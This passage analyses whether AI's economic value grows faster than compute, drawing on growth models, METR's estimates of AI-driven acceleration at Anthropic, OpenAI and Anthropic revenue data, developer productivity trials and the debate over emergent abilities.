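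Barak also uses the economist Benjamin Jones's version of the complements formula to calculate the most that automating one sector could raise output. If the sector makes up a share x of the economy, full automation multiplies output by at most 1/(1 − x). For software, at about 2 per cent of the economy, the maximum gain is about 2 per cent. For all cognitive work, which he puts at 30 per cent or more, it is a little over 40 per cent. Spread over a decade, that would add about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth, more than twice the Goldman Sachs forecast he cites. The maximum gains are higher if AI also produces ideas that make other sectors more productive.

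### From compute to output in one model

Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025), an economic model, to join these links. Users set assumptions about AI and the economy, and the model simulates the results. Automation stays at its present level until effective compute reaches a starting point. The share of tasks that AI can do then rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute until it reaches 100 per cent. The distance between these two points, in factors of ten, is the "FLOP gap" (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). If the gap is four, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates about a quarter of the tasks that AI could not do at the starting point.

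The number of AI workers on each task depends on how much compute the economy devotes to running them. *GATE* treats tasks as complements and combines them with capital and, optionally, a resource in fixed supply such as land. Part of the output then goes into more chips and better software, which raises effective compute.

A simplified version of the model isolates the effect of the automation curve. It assumes that the elasticity between tasks is 0.5 and that AI output is unlimited in every automated task. When AI has automated a share f of tasks, the economy's effective supply of labour is 1/(1 − f) times its original level if displaced workers can't change tasks. If they all move to the remaining tasks (the model's default), it is 1/(1 − f)² times that level. With half the tasks automated, each remaining task then gets twice as many people, so effective labour quadruples instead of doubling.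 After the bend at the starting point, effective labour is concave in compute until compute is within a factor of about 7 of T if workers can't change tasks, or about 20 if they move. These factors don't depend on the size of the FLOP gap.

So over most of the range, *GATE*'s acceleration has to come from its other assumptions. A small FLOP gap means that automation takes fewer doublings of compute, and heavy investment makes those doublings happen quickly. In the final stage, the most important assumption is that AI eventually does every task. The economy can then increasingly use its savings to build more workers, which isn't normally possible, and it grows by accumulating capital and compute together. That growth can be very fast, but output rises only roughly in proportion to capital and compute. *GATE* notes that models of this type tend to predict that growth levels off after full automation.

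The paper acknowledges several weaknesses in its model. A single planner makes all the investment decisions, seeking the best outcome for everyone, whereas real companies compete and capture only part of the benefit. Shortages of training data don't slow AI down. Tasks differ only in difficulty, so a plumber's work and a lawyer's are on one scale, even though AI has progressed more slowly in physical work. No new tasks appear for people. These omissions mostly make the model's projections too fast, while leaving out inventions that raise productivity in the rest of the economy makes them too slow. An optional setting lets investors doubt that automation will ever be complete, which delays investment, but in the simulation they always prove too pessimistic.

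Barak links automation to time horizons instead. He assumes that the share of tasks taking a person at least a given time is inversely proportional to that time, so each doubling of the horizon halves the share of tasks that AI can't do. If the horizon doubled every six months, an industry would go from half automated to 97 per cent automated in two years. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, it would take a little over a year.

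This assumption can be combined with the exponent of 0.62 that relates the horizon to compute in Ho and colleagues' fits. If AI output is unlimited in automated tasks and workers stay in their current tasks, effective labour grows as compute to the power 0.62. If workers move between tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, the exponent doubles to 1.24, making effective labour convex in compute. But if the stock of buildings and machines is fixed, output grows only as effective labour to the power 0.6, which lowers the exponent to 0.74. So returns to compute can change from concave to convex and back depending on assumptions about the labour market and construction, even if the AI is the same.

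Barak calls his assumption extremely aggressive because it leaves out how slowly firms adopt what is technically possible. Over the past 80 years, the automated share of tasks has risen slowly and steadily. He suggests that automating about 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year might be more realistic. The ceiling on output would then rise by about 10 per cent a year, still several times the usual growth rate of a rich economy.

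### Explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, ask whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as rich economies do now, which they define as at least 30 per cent a year. They give three arguments that it could, and only the first relies on output being convex in inputs. Once machines can do all the work, including research, output is

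Y = A × K^β

where K is the stock of machines, computers included, and A is the level of technology. Doubling K multiplies output directly by 2^β. It also makes twice the research effort possible, which in the long run multiplies A by 2^(λ/φ). Here λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and φ how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Output more than doubles if

β + λ/φ > 1

Economists usually take β to be about 1, because a second copy of every factory should produce as much as the first. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of how fast ideas have become harder to find, which puts λ/φ at about 0.32, and calculate that growth would accelerate if β exceeded 0.68. If β were 0.9, doubling all the machines would eventually raise output 2.3-fold. Each round of investment would then pay for a proportionally larger one, and growth would keep speeding up until something outside the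 formula stopped it.

Their second argument does not depend on new ideas. Suppose that AI workers are as productive as the average American worker, and that people can build more of them. Growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if an AI worker costs less than about $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the savings rate. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost at about $15,000, based on 2023 hardware prices and an estimate of how much computation a human brain does. At that cost, saving a fifth of output would be enough, and many countries already save that much. The brain estimate is very rough, and the calculation assumes software that uses computation as efficiently as the brain does. Still, the example shows that growth can be explosive even when returns are only proportional.

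The third argument is compatible with diminishing returns. If automation raises output by a large amount, growth is very fast during the change, even if it stops afterwards. In the complements example, unlimited AI output can only double total output. Doubling over 30 years means growth of 2.3 per cent a year, but doubling within about 2.6 years would meet the definition of explosive growth, even though output follows the same concave curve in both cases.

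This is why Erdil and Besiroglu are unimpressed by critics who name a bottleneck without calculating how much growth it would still permit. They examine nine objections:

- Regulation could hold AI back.
- Land, energy or other inputs that investment can't multiply could run short.
- Automation could proceed slowly.
- Developers could fail to make AI do what people want.
- Research could turn out harder than expected.
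- The gains could fail to show up in productivity statistics.
- Customers could prefer goods and services from people.
- Earlier technological revolutions did not speed growth up.
- Physical limits could intervene.

They think most of these are unlikely to settle the question alone. They take regulation more seriously, but doubt that governments could coordinate long enough to keep growth down. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

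Much of the disagreement is about whether AI replaces people in nearly all work or only in most of it. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that some of the objections don't take seriously an AI that can do almost anything a worker can. But whether AI will become that capable is the point in dispute, and their own models apply growth theory to conditions that nobody has observed. Growth is almost inevitably fast in a model where workers can be built, so that result can't be evidence that such workers are coming.

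### Whether intelligence itself runs into limits

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in testing machine intelligence, raised a more basic doubt in March 2026. He suggested that intelligence is the efficiency with which a mind turns information into solutions, and that this efficiency has a maximum. In his view, clever people are already close enough to that maximum that further improvement would be marginal. Machines have more memory and speed, but people already get much of that benefit from computers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made a similar argument about particular tasks. An election result depends partly on chance, so a model can't forecast it much better than a good team of people can.

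Chollet's diminishing returns would add to those in the scaling laws, because each step in capability would be worth less and take more compute. If a perfect forecaster could correctly predict 80 per cent of close elections and the best people already predict 77 per cent, no amount of compute could improve on them by more than three percentage points.

The limit evidently depends on the field. In 2026, AI models settled mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so people can't have been near the best possible performance there. Even in fields where people are near the limit, a computer has advantages that don't depend on being smarter than a person. A company can run a million copies of a competent agent, or have one watch every sensor in a factory at once and suggest small improvements all day. These advantages are a good reason to expect AI to be very valuable,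 but a weaker reason to expect convexity, because costs rise with the number of copies, as in Altman's example, and the copies' output faces the same bottlenecks as any other AI output.

Quality and quantity can reinforce each other, though. Suppose a better model raises the chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt from zero to one in a thousand. If attempts are independent and a computer can check the answers, 5,000 attempts will solve it with a probability of about 99 per cent. Running many copies of the model on this problem therefore becomes valuable only after the model improves. However, computers can't check the answers to many valuable problems.

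### When AI improves AI

AI research is a special case because its product can do some of the next round of research. *GATE* describes software progress with the same kind of equation that Erdil and Besiroglu use for technology in general. If S is the efficiency of AI software and R is research effort, then

growth rate of S ∝ R^λ / S^φ

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose that agents do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling S lets the chips run twice as many agents, so R is proportional to S, and the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ−φ). Progress speeds up only if λ is greater than φ. With λ at 0.75 and φ at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 16 per cent less time than the last. With the two values swapped, each takes 19 per cent longer.

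If λ/φ were 0.32, as it is for technology in general, this loop would slow down unless the number of chips also grew. The ratio may be higher for AI software, which is a much younger field. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, noted that some economic models predict that automating AI research would compress many years of progress into months, but that considerable disagreement remained.

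METR has since looked for the effect at Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing about 15 people and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

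*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. There is therefore some evidence about the cause of this acceleration, but none about the cause of the bend in OpenAI's pretraining loss.

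Outsiders can't examine most of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. He adds that the public models' scores alone would be consistent with a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos, and that only the scores of unreleased models rule this out.

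Including models from other developers lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Lewis's doubt that index points are equal steps also applies here.

The doubling also implies strongly diminishing returns within the research process. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double overall progress. Ho and colleagues' estimates of how much each contributes give a similar figure, about 2.8 times.

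Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as people. If compute for experiments and researchers' labour matter equally, algorithmic progress grows only as the square root of labour. Cotra widens the range for algorithmic progress to between 2 and 3 times, which would require labour to go 4 to 9 times as fast. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she estimates that labour must go about 10 times as fast to double progress. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times.

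Coding shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Kwa (2026), also at METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He concludes that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make a researcher more than twice as productive, but possibly far less than eight times as productive. This is his own view, and others at METR disagree. A comment on Kwa's note describes the limiting case. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, even instant coding can only double the useful output. Much of the extra code may then go into trying ideas that were not worth testing before.

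Despite diminishing returns to labour, AI progress can still accelerate if better models keep speeding up researchers quickly enough to offset new ideas getting harder to find and experiments being scarce. Cotra thinks a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. METR's figures show that AI has already raised the pace of progress, but they cover only about one year of faster progress, which is too short to show whether the increase will compound.

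They also measure progress per year, whereas the argument for ever more spending depends on returns per unit of compute. Research agents use compute too, so a full account would have to count both the compute needed to run them and the gains to every later model they improve. A developer that counts those later gains may sensibly spend more than its current customers would justify. For everyone else, faster progress mainly means reaching the thresholds sooner. In the bell-shaped example, doubling the pace would take the economy from 2 per cent of jobs to 50 per cent in half the time, and the economy would also reach the concave part of the curve sooner.

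## What revenue, productivity and employment data show

AI companies' accounts record what customers have paid, whereas models of economic growth rest largely on assumptions. In January 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer compared the company's revenue with its compute in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). Friar measures compute in gigawatts of electrical power and reports annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

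| Year | Compute | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

In two years compute grew 9.5-fold and revenue tenfold. The exponent of revenue in compute is ln(10) / ln(9.5), or 1.02, almost exactly at the border of 1 between concave and convex. Friar attributes the match to a "flywheel" in which compute improves the models, better models attract customers, and revenue from those customers funds more compute. She adds that more compute in those years would have brought in customers and revenue faster.

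The exponent is a rough estimate. A compute figure of 0.2 gigawatts could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, and a revenue figure of $2 billion anything from $1.5 to $2.5 billion, so with rounding alone the exponent could be anywhere from roughly 0.8 to 1.3. Measuring compute in gigawatts also understates its growth, because newer chips do more calculation per watt. If OpenAI's chips did twice as much per watt in 2025 as in 2023, its compute grew 19-fold and the exponent was about 0.78.

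### Whether the compute brought in the revenue

In February 2026 Ben West asked Toby Ord about these figures in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). West understood OpenAI to be arguing that value rises exponentially along with costs, so the spending is justified. He noted that a naive reading of METR's time horizons suggests otherwise. If an hour of a person's work always costs the same, a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, which can't justify more than twice the compute. West thought this reading too simple, and asked whether anyone had evidence of how a model's value changes with its capability.

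Ord offered no such evidence and doubted that OpenAI's figures provided it. The match between revenue and compute was so perfect that it made him suspicious. It was unclear what the compute figure covered, and he did not believe that the growth in compute had caused the growth in revenue. Because 1/loss rises only as compute to the power 0.05, revenue could grow in proportion to compute only if it rose as the 20th power of 1/loss, even as OpenAI moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. An exponent of 1 between compute and revenue might be natural in physics, but revenue also depends on how much people want extra intelligence, what competitors do, whether there are new customers left to find, and the shift from large training bills to costs that come with each customer. Ord saw no reason why these factors should cancel out to leave an exponent of 1.

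He thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. A company that always spends the same multiple of its revenue on compute will show an exponent of 1 even if the compute doesn't increase sales. Another possibility was that OpenAI chose its revenue, by charging just enough for revenue to keep pace with what investors had put in and otherwise keeping prices low to gain users. He did not believe that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought ten times the revenue. Another commenter in the thread called the charts marketing, and a third predicted that OpenAI would never publish them again because the correlation wouldn't last.

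Ord is right about causation, but an exponent of 1 is less of a coincidence than he suggests. AI companies use much of their compute to answer customers' requests. If customers want more than a company can supply, tripling that compute could triple its sales. OpenAI's revenue could therefore track its compute, at a roughly constant price per unit of compute, without its models getting any better. The exponent would then reflect the sale of more copies, as in Altman's example of a thousand agents, and would not show whether a more capable model is worth disproportionately more.

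This reading also makes it easiest to accept Friar's belief that more compute would have raised revenue, since a company short of capacity turns customers away. A proper test would need compute to change for a reason unrelated to demand, such as a data centre opening a year late. OpenAI may have the data for such a test, since Friar writes that capacity sometimes runs ahead of usage and sometimes behind it. Three annual figures are far too few.

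### The accounts for 2026

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal. That was up from about $6.7 billion in the second quarter and about 2.6 times the figure a year earlier. The operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, but the adjusted operating margin improved from −150 to −109 per cent.

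OpenAI's total costs rose by a quarter, from about $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion, while its revenue grew by half. Those growth rates look like increasing returns, but revenue rose by only $3.3 billion, or about 80 cents for each extra dollar of costs. Neither comparison shows whether the spending will be profitable, because much of it goes on models that OpenAI has yet to sell.

Anthropic's accounts are more detailed because it filed a prospectus before selling shares to the public. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports from the filing that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, but only 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Over the year to that second quarter, revenue grew 1,368 per cent and compute costs 300 per cent. The investment research firm Sacra puts compute and infrastructure spending in the third quarter at $9.9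 billion, which raised the ratio to about 58 cents per dollar of revenue.

| Company and period | Revenue multiplied by | Compute multiplied by | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 (compute in gigawatts) | 10 | 9.5 | 1.0 |
| Anthropic, Q2 2025 to Q2 2026 (compute in dollars) | 14.7 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic, Q2 to Q3 2026 (compute in dollars) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

An exponent of 1.9 is consistent with Altman's argument. It comes from the year when use of Anthropic's coding agents grew rapidly, which fits the idea that agents had become good enough for developers to pay for. But spreading a fixed cost over more customers can also make revenue grow faster than compute spending. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a quarter on compute for training, plus 30 cents on compute to serve each dollar of revenue. Its compute costs $1.15 billion when quarterly revenue is $500 million,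 and $4 billion when revenue is $10 billion. Revenue has grown 20-fold while compute spending has grown 3.5-fold, which gives an exponent of 2.4 even if the model has not improved.

The drop to 0.7 is also weak evidence of diminishing returns, because a different assumption about the price of rented compute can put the exponent above 1. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's amended prospectus, which attributes the quarter's loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute bought under long contracts, and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. If the short-term compute cost twice the normal rate, and Anthropic used none in the second quarter, compute grew only about 1.3-fold and the exponent was about 1.4.

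Rijo also reports customer data from Anthropic that bear on Ord's doubts. About 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over the previous year, and net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers pay now with what they paid a year earlier, was about 900 per cent. Total revenue in the third quarter was 12 times its level a year before, so most of the growth came from existing customers buying much more.

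This is the closest the accounts come to answering West's question. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task an agent can finish grows about tenfold in a year, and existing customers' spending rose about as fast. We would expect that if value were proportional to task length, a relationship West thought too simple, and there is no sign here that value grows faster than task length. The comparison is loose, because spending also rises when a company gives the same tool to more of its staff.

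### How much of the value reaches the accounts

Revenue excludes what customers gain beyond the price they pay, which can be nearly all of the benefit. By the break-even calculation from *GDPval*'s data, an expert using GPT-5 saves about $54 a task, while running the model costs less than a dollar. If the developer charges a dollar a task, its revenue is under 2 per cent of the benefit.

Competition moves more of the benefit to customers. Anthropic said that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Revenue grew by $5.4 billion and would otherwise have grown by about $6 billion. The lower prices did not make the models less valuable to customers. If prices fall fast enough, the value of AI to society can be convex in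 compute while a developer's revenue is concave.

Investors' money has the opposite effect, because it can support use that customers wouldn't pay for in full. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's reported audited figures for 2025 as $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs, so revenue covered 38% of costs. By the third quarter of 2026 it covered about 48%. Anthropic depends less on outside money, with operating cash flow of $6.6 billion over the first nine months of 2026 according to Sacra, but its share sale in November still raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. A developer that makes a loss isn't necessarily selling its product below cost, since it may charge enough to cover serving its customers and lose money only on research.

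Even the headline figures depend on definitions. OpenAI's audited revenue of $13 billion for 2025 is compatible with Friar's $20 billion, because her figure is annualised from the latest and largest months. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals aren't directly comparable either. 金融界 notes that Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

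Revenue may also lag capability, which makes the data harder still to interpret. In January 2026 Friar wrote about a "capability overhang", the gap between what AI can do and the value organisations get from it. Estrada (2026), in *There’s a ‘mismatch’ between AI’s abilities and the value companies are capturing*, quotes her as saying that the heaviest users draw on seven times as much intelligence as the average user. If she is right, part of this year's revenue comes from customers learning to use last year's models and would have arrived without new compute. Plotting revenue against compute would then overstate the return on the new compute.

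### What customers pay for the best model

If small improvements are worth a lot, customers should pay much more for the best model than for one slightly behind it. The third quarter of 2026 offers a rough test, because the relative positions of the two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, changed. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from about 144 per cent to 47 per cent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with rivals' in practical quality. He says people disliked several Opus releases and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, and he also mentions a claim that usage is seasonally weak in those months. OpenAI's growth picked up, which The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes to demand for its recent models and business products.

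The shift between the two companies was smaller than the growth rates suggest. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue grew at almost the same rate in the third quarter, so Anthropic's share of their combined total only fell from about 63.3 per cent to 62.9. Customers didn't leave one company for the other. Price also played a part, since The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits OpenAI's recovery partly to "aggressive price cuts". When customers switch to a better model that has also just become cheaper, we learn little about what the quality alone was worth to them.

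In 2026 many businesses began to use the best models less often, sending everyday work to the cheapest model that can do it and keeping the most capable ones for the hardest tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value*. Some use software that picks a model for each request, and others are trying open models. Customers would behave this way if the value of a task levels off once a model is good enough at it. For those tasks, they will pay almost nothing extra for a better model.

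Friar responded by proposing that customers measure "useful intelligence per dollar". She wants them to count the full cost of each successful task, including retries and human review, instead of the price per token. Axios points out that OpenAI has an interest in this measure because its models are among the most expensive. The arithmetic can go either way. If a customer repeats a task until it succeeds, and attempts are independent, the expected cost of a success is

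(a + r) / p

where a is the cost of a run, r the cost of a review and p the success rate. Compare a strong model that costs $5 a run and succeeds 90 per cent of the time with a weak one that costs $1 and succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

| Cost of a review | Strong model, cost per success | Weak model, cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $7.78 | $3.75 |
| $30 | $38.89 | $38.75 |
| $60 | $72.22 | $76.25 |

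The weak model is clearly better value when review is cheap, the two are equal when review costs $30, and the strong model is better value when review is expensive. The premium for the strong model is larger where nobody reviews the work and failures cost a lot. In the earlier example, where an uncaught failure loses $1,000, raising the success rate from 97 to 99 per cent is worth $22 a task without a check and only $2 with one. A developer whose model leads by two points can therefore charge a high premium for some work and none for the rest. Its revenue depends on how much work there is of each kind, which changes as cheaper models catch up.

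### Trials on real work

Trials can measure what AI adds without relying on prices. METR ran the best-known one between February and June 2025, with 16 experienced developers who maintained open-source software. According to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, they supplied 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, which mostly meant the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmer Simon Willison highlights the surprising result that tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

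METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but largely lost confidence in it. In a February 2026 update, METR (2026) explains that a growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that some participants held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. Both kinds of selection remove the cases where AI helps most, so the true gain was probably larger than the measured one. Some developers also ran agents on several jobs at once, which made the time spent on any one job hard to define. METR still concludes that recent models speed developers up materially.

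An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimates a speed-up of 6 per cent across the whole sample, 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25 per cent for the developer who gained most. If the missing tasks resembled the ones developers expected to benefit, including them would raise the average to between 6 and 12 per cent. The average would be higher if the missing tasks were the extreme cases, which seems likely when people refuse to do them by hand.

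These gains are far smaller in proportion than the change in capability. Time horizons rose from about one hour for the models of early 2025 to about five for those at the end of that year. If tasks went from taking 19 per cent longer with AI to taking 6 per cent less time, AI-assisted output per hour rose by a factor of about 1.27. An employer, though, can choose not to use a tool that slows its staff down, so to the employer AI went from being worth nothing to saving 6 per cent or more of a developer's time. The value curve therefore bent upward where the tool began to help, as it does at any reliability threshold, but two trials are too few to show what happened to the slope afterwards.

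*GDPval* has the same bend, at the break-even rate of about 24 per cent. Above that rate, each additional percentage point of good attempts saves $3.61, up to a maximum of about $274. GPT-5 scored above the break-even rate, but GPT-4o scored below it and so had no value to anyone free to ignore it. In December 2025, four months after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the expert 70.9 per cent of the time. If a tie counts as good enough, GPT-5.2 would save about $169, up from $54 for GPT-5, though part of the increase comes from including ties. Value rose far faster than the score at first, and linearly with it after the bend.

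This straight line assumes that businesses can use the winning outputs as graders saw them. The test gives the model a well-specified task and the necessary files, so it leaves out the work of finding out what a client wants. A saving of $169 on such a task can be much smaller in an office.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, comes closer to paid employment. It consists of 240 projects from freelancers in fields such as architecture, video and game design, which took people a median of about 11.5 hours. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. At launch the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5 per cent of the projects. That figure predates all 2026 models. The table shows how steeply such a score can climb if every project takes 11.5 hours and agents have a constant half-life. Its last column assumes,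 as in Ho and colleagues' fits, that the horizon grows as compute to the power 0.62.

| 50% horizon | Projects completed | Relative compute | Added per extra unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.03% | 1 | – |
| 2 hours | 1.9% | 3.1 | 0.9 points |
| 4 hours | 13.6% | 9.4 | 1.9 points |
| 8 hours | 36.9% | 29 | 1.2 points |
| 16 hours | 60.8% | 88 | 0.4 points |

The share of projects completed rises sevenfold when the horizon increases from two to four hours. Returns to compute increase until about that point and diminish after it, even though most projects are still not completed. Scores on a test where agents start close to zero will show convexity for a while almost regardless of the underlying economics, and the dollar value to a client who pays only for finished projects would follow the same curve.

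### The whole economy

OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $108 billion, or roughly 0.1 per cent of world output. If customers get five times what they pay, the benefit is about 0.5 per cent of output. If value had grown as compute to the power 0.8, the benefit would have been about 0.08 per cent of output when compute was a tenth of its present amount. With an exponent of 1.2, it would have been about 0.03 per cent. The difference between clearly concave and clearly convex value is therefore about 0.05 percentage points of output, and statisticians routinely revise their growth estimates by more than that. Another tenfold increase in compute would be more informative, because the benefit would then rise to about 3 per cent of output with the lower exponent and 8 per cent with the higher one.

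Developer trials lead to a similar conclusion. Software is about 2 per cent of the economy in Barak's calculation. If AI saved every developer 6 per cent of their time and they used it to produce more, total output would rise by only about 0.13 per cent. If every developer saved 25 per cent, as the one who gained most did, output would rise by about 0.7 per cent.

Productivity statistics can still rule out some strong claims about AI's present effects. Barak's formula implies that fully automating cognitive work would raise output by more than 40 per cent, and Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as at least 30 per cent a year. No large economy has had gains on either scale. The statistics reflect only what AI has done so far and how widely firms have adopted it, so they leave open whether value will rise more steeply if AI becomes more reliable.

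A rise in measured output wouldn't settle whether AI's economic value is convex in capability. Data centres count as investment when companies build them, so they add to output before anyone has used the models they run. Anthropic alone has committed about $895 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo. Output statistics also miss some benefits of AI, such as the free time of a worker who uses it to finish early and goes home.

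Employment figures are an even less direct measure of value. If every dollar the two companies earn replaced a dollar of American pay, at $100,000 a job, AI would have displaced about 1.1 million workers, or 0.7 per cent of the roughly 160 million jobs on American payrolls. American employers lay off or dismiss more than a million people in an ordinary month, so losses of that size spread over a year or two would be hard to see in the national totals. Actual displacement could be smaller, because many customers are outside the United States or use AI for work that nobody did before, or much larger, because a dollar spent on a model can replace many dollars of labour.

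The direction of a change in employment is also ambiguous, because cheaper work can mean more jobs or fewer, depending on how elastic demand is. Customers gain either way, but more when demand is elastic. A boom in hiring programmers could therefore accompany a larger gain in value than layoffs would, and neither would measure how much compute the gain required.

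## Whether thresholds exist and can be identified in advance

The evidence so far doesn't rule out a steep rise in value once AI becomes more reliable. People who expect one usually believe that models haven't yet crossed some threshold, and they could be wrong in three ways. Capability may improve smoothly. It may jump without producing a jump in economic value. Or thresholds may exist but be impossible to locate until models have crossed them.

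### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about sudden jumps in ability since at least 2022, when *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al.) defined an ability as emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. In three-digit addition, for example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no sums right, but the 13-billion-parameter version, trained with about 2 × 10^22 calculations, did far better. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion parameters and about 10^23 calculations. Wei and colleagues listed dozens of such cases and concluded that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

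Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a model's loss per token is ℓ, it gets a token right with probability e^(−ℓ). If an answer has n tokens, and the model scores only when all of them are right, then

accuracy = e^(−nℓ)

This is the formula for an agent's success over many steps, with tokens in place of steps. The made-up figures below are for five-digit answers from a series of models, each with half the loss of the one before.

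| Loss per digit | Chance a digit is right | Chance the whole answer is right | Average wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 78% | 0.2 |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily from each model to the next. But on a test of 100 sums, the first model would almost certainly score zero and the second would get about two right, so anyone who looked only at whole answers would think that neither could add and that the ability first appeared in the next two models.

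Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3. When they gave partial credit for the same answers, the improvement became smooth. When they wrote many more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that over 92 per cent of the abilities others had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They then made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them harshly enough.

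Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. This is a good answer for the economic question because customers decide how to score the work, and a payment with only four of its five digits right has failed. An ability can therefore improve smoothly while its usefulness jumps, and the argument of Schaeffer and colleagues doesn't make that jump less real to the person paying. Wei's point applies less well to a draft report, which a client can use after an hour of editing.

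The explanation also doesn't cover every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used a continuous measure, the probability that models gave to the correct answer, on two multiple-choice exams. Scores still began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others. In some of the remaining cases, training runs that differ only in random seed end up in two distinct groups.

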